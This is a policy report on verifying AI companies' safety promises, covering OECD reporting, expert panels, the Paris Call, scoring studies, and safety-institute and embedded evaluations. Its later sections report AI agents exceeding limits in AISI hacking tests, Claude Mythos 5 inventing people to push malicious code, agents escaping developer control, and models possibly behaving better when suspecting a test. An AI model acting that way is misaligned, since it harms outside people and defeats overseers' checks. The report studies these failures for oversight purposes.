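The OECD lists the names and logos of participating organisations on a web page, but stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation for giving information it did not believe to be accurate, or for acting inconsistently with its answers. OECD staff do not check the answers, so someone else would have to discover the problem.

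The questionnaire is useful because it makes companies' claims easier for other people to check. A company that might otherwise say nothing about how it protects its model weights has to write something under its own name, next to its competitors' answers to the same question. An employee who knows that the answer is false can point to a specific sentence, and a journalist can notice that one company's answer is much vaguer than the rest. But a government benefits only if someone reads the individual answers, and most officials will see a summary.

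### Reports by panels of experts

A panel of experts can compare what companies say with independent research, which the OECD's staff do not do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the best-known attempt. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, leads it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report does not recommend specific policies. Governments are supposed to draw their own conclusions from its evidence, so the sources of that evidence matter.

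Some of the report's evidence comes from companies. For example, it counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Anyone can confirm the count by finding the documents, but it does not establish whether the companies follow them. The report also says that most risk management remains voluntary and that reliable testing before release has become harder.

Australia's government has repeated the same finding. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an earlier paper by the same experts, says that 12 companies "have published their own frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025" and that "implementation can be mixed". The department kept the most important caution, but its wording could suggest that all 12 frameworks were new in 2025, whereas the 2026 report's count includes companies that only updated an existing one.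 An Australian official could therefore overestimate how fast the industry is improving.

The United Nations now has its own panel, which published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, says the panel's work is meant for governments everywhere, "not just the handful of countries where AI is developed". Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the panel's next report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel may be many delegations' main source of information about companies they have never dealt with.

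According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are "independent of any government, company or institution". The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, says they come from academia, industry, civil society and the technical community. Both descriptions can be true, because someone from industry can give a personal opinion. A panel with no industry experience might misread technical documents. But a delegate who has seen only the first description might not think to ask which members have worked for AI companies.

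Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and also leads the other report, so if both reports made the same judgement about companies' safety practices, a government should not treat this as agreement between two unconnected groups.

Officials can also exaggerate how much a panel has checked. When the UN report came out, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that AI's unequal benefits and the risk that it would displace workers were "now on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside", according to UN News (2026). He was not talking about whether companies keep their safety promises, but a speechwriter could easily apply "independently verified" to the whole report by mistake.

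### The Paris Call of November 2026

Companies made more pledges at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, where the organisers grouped discussions under seven themes called "chakras". The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the summit in a newsletter issue titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

President Emmanuel Macron of France tried again on 9 November 2026, hosting a meeting that about 50 people joined in Paris and by video. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions. Only five of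 the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments signed the Paris Call, and none of those five was Chinese.

Two governments published different lists of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and notes that others may still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

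The texts also differ on verification. In the Dutch version and the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French president's office, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. Canada appears to have posted its text about an hour before France did, so it may have used an earlier draft. An official who cites the Canadian page would not know that the signatories had agreed that verification was urgent, though the change imposes no new duty on anyone.

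The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. There is a reasonable case for this condition, because the signatories include Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters, and it would be wasteful to test its products for every risk posed by OpenAI's most capable model. But the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so a developer could decline a test of its most dangerous model and still claim to have kept its promise.

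The promise to build ways of shutting models down is firmer. It covers training, released products and internal use, where many existing rules are weakest. But it extends only to operations within a developer's control, and the developer has to know that something is wrong before it can act. OpenAI says it had to learn from Hugging Face, another signatory, that it had lost control of its agents in July 2026.

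The signatories committed in general terms to sharing information about incidents and building early-warning systems. The more specific wording is more tentative: they "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration does not establish whom another company would have to tell, or how quickly, if its agents escaped.

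CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits, although countries had agreed in Seoul two and a half years earlier to work on them. Some other safety organisations, including SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero, support the text. One argument in its favour is that the signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, officials in a country with no AI industry could compare results for themselves, but they would still need a way to know which results a company had withheld as sensitive.

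Macron's account of the meeting made the commitments sound stronger than they were in the text. In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, he wrote in French that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities. The first was better, independent and public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models. He did not mention that developers would support independent tests only where appropriate, or that signatories could keep sensitive findings private. If "everyone" meant everyone at the meeting, it was also inaccurate, because Bessent's government had not signed.

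The Indian magazine Open then reported, in *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, that participants had "backed independent public assessments of advanced AI models". The article correctly attributed this to Macron, and "backed" is more cautious than "committed". But like his post, its summary of the talks left out the conditions. An official in Delhi who relied on that summary could conclude that OpenAI had agreed to public, independent testing of every advanced model.

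### From a questionnaire to a headline

The Hiroshima questionnaire led to a longer chain of repetition, this time starting with the companies' own answers. The OECD analysed the first reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* in September 2025. Zawya's news story *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) then presented the analysis to a wider audience.

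| Step | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A company answers the questionnaire | What the company believed, or said it believed, about its own practices on that date |
| The OECD publishes the answers | The company answered every question, and its links work |
| The OECD analyses the answers | What the participating organisations report doing, and how their reports compare |
| Zawya reports on the analysis | Leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" |

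The story's opening sentence attributes this conclusion to "a new OECD report". A reader would naturally think that the OECD had examined the systems, or at least the steps. The next paragraph explains that the report analyses voluntary reporting by companies and other organisations, but someone who quotes only the opening sentence would pass on the claim with no sign that the companies were its source. The opening sentence also drops the qualifier "to the best of their knowledge", and its present tense hides the fact that the companies had submitted their answers months earlier.

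The claim sounds better supported at the end of this chain than at the beginning, although nobody has tested it along the way. None of the steps was improper. The OECD is open about what it does not check, and a news story has to be shorter than the report it describes. The analysis could also be right, since companies may well have been making their systems more secure.

A government can count the same evidence twice when a company's claim appears in more than one document. In the earlier example of 100 companies, all 60 sound companies and 8 of the 40 unsound ones claimed to be sound, so a company that made the claim had a 0.88 probability of being sound. Suppose an official reads the claim in a summit text and again in an expert report, and treats the two as independent evidence. The official would calculate that an unsound company had a one-in-25 chance of being described as sound in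 both, and would put the probability that the company is sound at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.04), or about 0.97. If both documents only repeated what the company said, the probability is still 0.88.

The difference could change a decision. If a mistake would lose the government 100, as in the earlier example, it needs a probability above 0.91 to accept the assurance. The official who counted the claim twice would accept it even though the evidence does not support it.

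The second document would add evidence if its authors had looked for false claims, even if they missed some. If they left out half of the false claims, an unsound company's chance of getting its claim into the report would fall from one in five to one in ten. A company whose claim appeared there would then be sound with probability 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94, which is high enough to justify relying on it.

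## Studies that score companies against their promises

Since 2025, several groups of academics and campaigners have tried to check what AI companies say by scoring the companies against their promises in Washington and Seoul or their own safety frameworks. Most had little to work from except what the companies had published.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the exact words of the original text, and made 480 judgements in all. They considered only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They thought this was fairer because each company controlled its own score.

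One indicator comes from the commitment to protect model weights, in which companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal them. To score OpenAI, the researchers read its main safety documents and ran an automated search for anything else the company had done since the start of 2023 that might count. Two researchers then scored it independently, each giving a source and a quotation, and its final score was zero.

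OpenAI scored zero because the researchers found no public evidence of a programme, which does not show that it broke its promise. The company may have had an excellent programme and kept it private, since a description could help a thief. It had promised to set one up but not to disclose it, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 companies have such a programme and half of those describe it publicly, while 4 of the 40 companies without one publish something that suggests they have one. Then 34 companies score a one, and 30 of them (88%) have a programme. The other 66 score a zero, but 30 of them (45%) also have a programme. An official who initially thought a company had a 60% chance of having a programme should therefore lower that estimate only to 45% on seeing a zero.

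A score of one also relies on what the company says. The researchers gave OpenAI and Microsoft marks for protecting their model weights because both companies said they had a secure research environment and controlled access to it, but did not inspect the environments or the access controls.

OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or 4 indicators out of 30. Wang and colleagues report an average overall score of 52% in the abstract on the journal's website and 53% in their first preprint. For protecting model weights, they report an average of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. They count Palantir among those 11, but the preprint's detailed table shows it with a full score. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average was 23%, which is still the lowest for any commitment.

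The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. Many companies received this credit by default because they made no models that produce sound or images. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. They did not measure what the companies were doing before signing, so the scores can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers.

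Eight companies had published accounts of how they were keeping the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of their claims. Meta said it had shared information about risks by publishing material on what its models could and could not do. The researchers gave no credit for this under information sharing, which they took to mean telling other companies or governments something not already public. Salesforce cited the rewards it pays to people who find security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

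The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check, because anyone can look for the document. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025 the list included 12 companies with frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft. Ten were among the 16 original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later.

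The number has not risen since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted 12 that December, when 20 companies had made the commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) also found 12 in September 2026. The six companies on METR's list without any framework are 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

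The Midas Project (2025) graded what the 16 original signatories had done by 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. METR credits Meta and xAI with a published framework because it recorded whether a document existed, while Midas judged whether the contents were what the companies had promised. Midas thought every company's risk thresholds were vague.

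SaferAI, a research nonprofit, studied the contents in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

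These percentages measure how much a company's framework covers of what an airline or a nuclear operator would have to write down, not how many promises the company kept. A company could follow every sentence of its framework and still score 34%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They are more worried that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word.

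### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, outside safety tests and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

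The scores for December 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
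| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by only 0.03. Between the two editions, the institute added an expert to the panel and indicators on safety incidents and military work, so a change this small is no evidence that OpenAI became less careful. xAI's drop of 0.52 is harder to dismiss, though the same changes could account for part of it.

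Mistral objected to the method. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its customers can download its models and add the safety controls they need, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone. The objection is fair for some indicators, since a company that releases its weights can't monitor every use of them. But it doesn't explain why Mistral still had no safety framework after signing the Seoul commitments.

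### Weakened promises

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. In its earlier framework, as METR quotes it, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Meta published a new version in April 2026, and the institute's reviewers judged that the company had backslid.

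Anthropic's change is the best documented. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, summarises the old policy as "if a model hits capability X, implement safeguard Y, or pause". The institute's reviewers say that since February 2026 the company has offered only "consideration" of a pause, depending on what its competitors do. An outsider could have accused Anthropic of breaking its old promise if it carried on without the safeguard, but it could now keep its promise by discussing a pause, even if it decided against one because a competitor was still building.

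Anthropic's chief scientist had blamed competition. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could have forced a ruinous delay. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

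If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's test results less reliable. A developer that must stop after a bad result has a strong reason to interpret an unclear one as good. Loosening the promise may make the test reports more reliable, but it also removes the pause that they were supposed to trigger. Officials face the same problem with any threshold that burdens a company when crossed, including one in a legally binding framework.

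The institute raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from C+ in December 2025 to B− in July 2026, although Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in between. The experts were grading the whole document, and they thought Anthropic's was the most detailed of the nine companies' frameworks. The higher grade would have misled a government that cared mainly about the pause.

### Changes that companies did not announce

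Anthropic dropped its pause pledge openly, but companies often change smaller promises without mentioning it. Zhu examined 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive framework versions and checked whether readers could learn what had changed from each company's own account of the revision. If a framework promises tests for dangerous abilities "including" biology and hacking, and the next version mentions only biology, Zhu counts this as a weakening. It would not count if the first version had said "for example" instead of "including".

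About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of cases, the company's own account didn't explain what had changed, and in 30% of all cases it didn't mention the change at all. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

These figures have some weaknesses. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 judgements individually, but no second person coded them independently. When a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu's rules counted it as weaker, which raises the 75% figure. The count also treats a dropped example the same as a dropped pledge to pause.

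Anthropic has partly addressed this problem since version 2.2 of its main safety policy by publishing each revision with every change marked. Zhu checked one marked-up version and found that it showed all five important changes. Without the markings, a reader would have missed two of them or learned only their general topic. California requires a company to explain why it changed its framework, but neither California nor the EU requires a list of the changes. A company can therefore justify a revision at length without revealing that it dropped a particular test.

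### Whether companies followed their frameworks

Comparing a framework with a company's conduct is harder than comparing two versions of a document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of this kind remained limited because most frameworks were new, public information was scarce and no standard audit existed. In Model Republic, a newsletter that draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, Gallagher describes several possible breaches. These are a watchdog's allegations, not findings by a court or regulator.

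OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, a month after SB 53 began requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. It was the first model the company rated "High" for hacking ability. According to Gallagher, that rating meant OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

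In its framework, Google promises new safety tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told Midas that its tests on Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had done further tests and the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had already been using that model for seven days. The public record does not show whether Google tested it before updating Deep Think. If Google did, it failed to disclose the tests rather than to run them.

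The clearest case is xAI's, because its framework set a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company wrote that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. California could not have punished this under SB 53, which was not yet in force, but in a similar case today its attorney general could compare a specific promise with a specific result.

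Companies can also choose which promises become legally binding. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, leaving its more detailed safety policy voluntary. Gallagher objects that the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the March 2026 version, however, lists "required mitigations" for some of those levels. Gallagher and the institute may be describing different versions, but outsiders can't easily check because, Zhu reports, Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier texts from the site that hosted them.

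Companies have responded similarly to another California law, AB 2013, which requires them to disclose information about their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI posted a short document with only high-level descriptions, and Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. A study that recorded only whether each company had posted something would give both the top score.

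### Why the rankings differ

| Study | What a high score reflects | Where the criteria came from | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of the actions promised in 2023 | The text that the companies signed | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| The Midas Project | Public fulfilment of the Seoul promise | The text that the companies signed | Anthropic B−, six companies F |
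| Stelling and colleagues | Detailed written commitments | Practice in other dangerous industries | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' opinion of documents, survey answers, test results and incidents | The institute, partly using SaferAI's work | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |

A company has little reason to object to being scored against a text it signed, though it may dispute the interpretation. It has more reason to object to some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators, such as whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A careful company that disagreed with the institute's politics could lose marks on both. Axios also noted that several of the experts are prominent critics of AI development.

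Only some of the studies report how much their scorers agreed. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%. Since about half of the final scores were ones, two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers disagreed on roughly seven indicators per company, and the whole team settled those cases by discussion. Given that much disagreement, OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic means little, but its 21-indicator lead over Apple is much too large for scorer disagreement to explain. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C was a consensus or an average of a B and a D.

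OpenAI's rank also depends heavily on what a study measures. It ranked first in the study by Wang and colleagues, which looked for evidence of promised actions up to the end of 2024. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, measures how much companies disclose about how they build and release their models. Among the six companies scored in every edition of the index, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to sixth in 2025. Both results can be right, and neither establishes whether OpenAI's models are safe.

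Some of these studies also share evidence. The Future of Life Institute based its indicators for safety frameworks on SaferAI's, and SaferAI also gave it the underlying evidence. Both rate Anthropic's framework highest, but one rating does not independently confirm the other.

### What governments can learn from the scores

These studies are most reliable about companies' documents. An official can learn from them that Mistral had no safety framework, or that Meta once promised to stop development, and can confirm it in a few minutes. The researchers are also more likely than a busy official to notice that a promise has disappeared from a new version of a document.

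These studies are much less reliable about whether a company's statements are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A government that used the institute's grades to decide whether to believe a company would therefore still be relying on the company's own statements, as read by seven experts. The outside safety tests in the institute's index don't depend on those statements, but they cover only a few of the 37 indicators and measure how a model behaves, not whether its developer keeps its promises.

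Scores could become less informative if a government attached rewards to them. Suppose it bought models only from companies that scored above 70% with Wang and colleagues' method. A company on 60% would need to meet four more indicators. It could set up an insider-threat programme, test its models more widely and pay outsiders to find flaws, or publish four pages claiming that it already did such things. The pages would cost far less, and the scorers could not tell the difference. The rule would also penalise a company that had good security but preferred not to describe it.

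Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part of it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that already pairs its commitments with its actions. Such reports would replace many of the zero scores with specific claims that an official with legal powers or an auditor with access to the company could check.

Questions from outsiders can also produce information that a company had not volunteered. In the institute's survey, OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its own use of a model, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A regulator could now ask how long that period lasted and what the model did during it.

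## Direct tests, outside evaluators and an experiment on auditors

Scoring studies can only compare a company's documents with each other, but a government that can run the company's model can also check the documents against what the model does. It may do this through a safety institute or depend on outside evaluators to whom the company has given access. In both cases, the company usually still decides how much the testers see.

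### How safety institutes get access

Britain's AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, with access agreed with their developers. For example, it tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release as part of what AISI calls an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. As a "trusted testing partner", it can also switch off the filters that developers add to stop people using a model for hacking. Testing without these filters shows roughly what someone who stole the model could do with it.

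The American institute, since renamed, also started with agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with it before and after release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the full agreement was not public. The announcement did not specify which results would require action, or what would happen if a company ignored them. Haven expected the institute to share its results, because its parent agency has a long tradition of public reporting. The institute has since stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the companies' own test reports were right.

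The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act. An institute without that right has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if it publishes a damaging report. AISI has published damaging findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that it doesn't simply protect its partners, but outsiders cannot tell how many findings an institute has decided not to publish.

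Even a cooperative company may show an institute too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, when the company's staff may already have been using it for months. Such a test cannot establish whether the company monitors every internal use, or how it responds when a model misbehaves. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But Kwon and Casper had already identified the same gap in the laws on frontier AI.

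Some questions are hard to answer even with good access. AISI describes tests for misalignment as "nascent", because they have to show whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is harder than showing what it can do.

### A test that supports a company's claim

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

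AISI could examine that claim itself, because it builds simulated company networks and measures how far models get in attacking them. Earlier in 2026, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a smaller network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the same attack would take a human about 20 hours.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over AISI's most difficult network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network was well defended, and its builders had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

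The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was also simulated, whereas Irregular, an AI security company, used real software and hardware in the tests described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the higher "Elite" tier. The two sets of tests therefore support the second route to a Critical rating better than the first, though either route is enough for the rating.

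OpenAI's claim that Astra was dangerous was unusually easy to support, because a single successful attack proves that a model can carry it out. If OpenAI had rated Astra below Critical, AISI could have disproved the rating with a successful attack, but a failed attack would have left open whether a better-designed test would have worked. Most of the claims that officials rely on are harder to support in the same way, because they are claims that a model lacks some dangerous capability.

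AISI ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards off, so the result also does not show whether those safeguards would stop a criminal from using Astra in the same way, which is the more important question for a release decision.

### Two accounts of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests went wrong. AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took unrequested actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

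AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It also admitted several mistakes. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it had to exceed its limits to finish the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the runs, and its security team noticed a problem only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI wrote that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved.

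In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed a need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken "a series of unauthorized actions" and noted that the internet access was deliberate. In October, after its own assessment of the incident, Anthropic was much harsher, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

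| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, nearly all by Mythos 5 | A series of unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 |
| Test conditions | Deliberate internet access, no filters, some faulty instructions | Deliberate internet access, no filters |
| Emphasis at first | The model's behaviour and AISI's own errors | How to test capable agents safely |
| What its author had reason to play down | Its weak monitoring and faulty instructions | The model's dishonesty |

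The two accounts agree on the main facts. Each also includes an admission its author would probably have preferred not to make, which is a reason to believe it. But AISI ran the test and kept the records that Anthropic analysed, so the accounts are not independent observations.

In August neither organisation could establish whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. AISI could investigate further because it had the records and could run the scenario again. It reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. This makes it less likely that the model attacked only because it thought everything was fictional. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were in a test,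 so they may have behaved better partly because they suspected one.

An honest tester can also easily miss a problem and truthfully report a clean result. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 1 of 35. If Sol's true rate is 1 in 35 and each run is independent, a developer that ran the exercise 35 times would have about a 36% chance of missing the problem, and one that ran it 10 times would have about a 75% chance.

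AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review of the incident. METR lists AISI among its funders and began working inside Anthropic in October, so it has ties to both organisations whose conduct it would review. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because few other organisations have the expertise.

### What evaluators inside companies can see and publish

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access to a company similar to an employee's. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such assessors in. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving METR "employee-like access", according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff got company equipment, a workspace and internal tools.

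A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
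| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own reports, with limits on some subjects |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |

Transluce describes the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

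Critics say OpenAI has not kept its September promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. An official who relied on the promise would have expected far more access than the assessors got.

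Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about publishing what OpenAI's staff tell it. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish it independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects readers from gossip, and a formal attestation gives a regulator a specific statement to hold the company to. But when Apollo has no other evidence, readers must rely on OpenAI's word.

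Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. It will, however, give its full findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which otherwise depends mostly on OpenAI's staff for information. The terms Transluce describes give neither California's nor Delaware's attorney general a right to the full findings.

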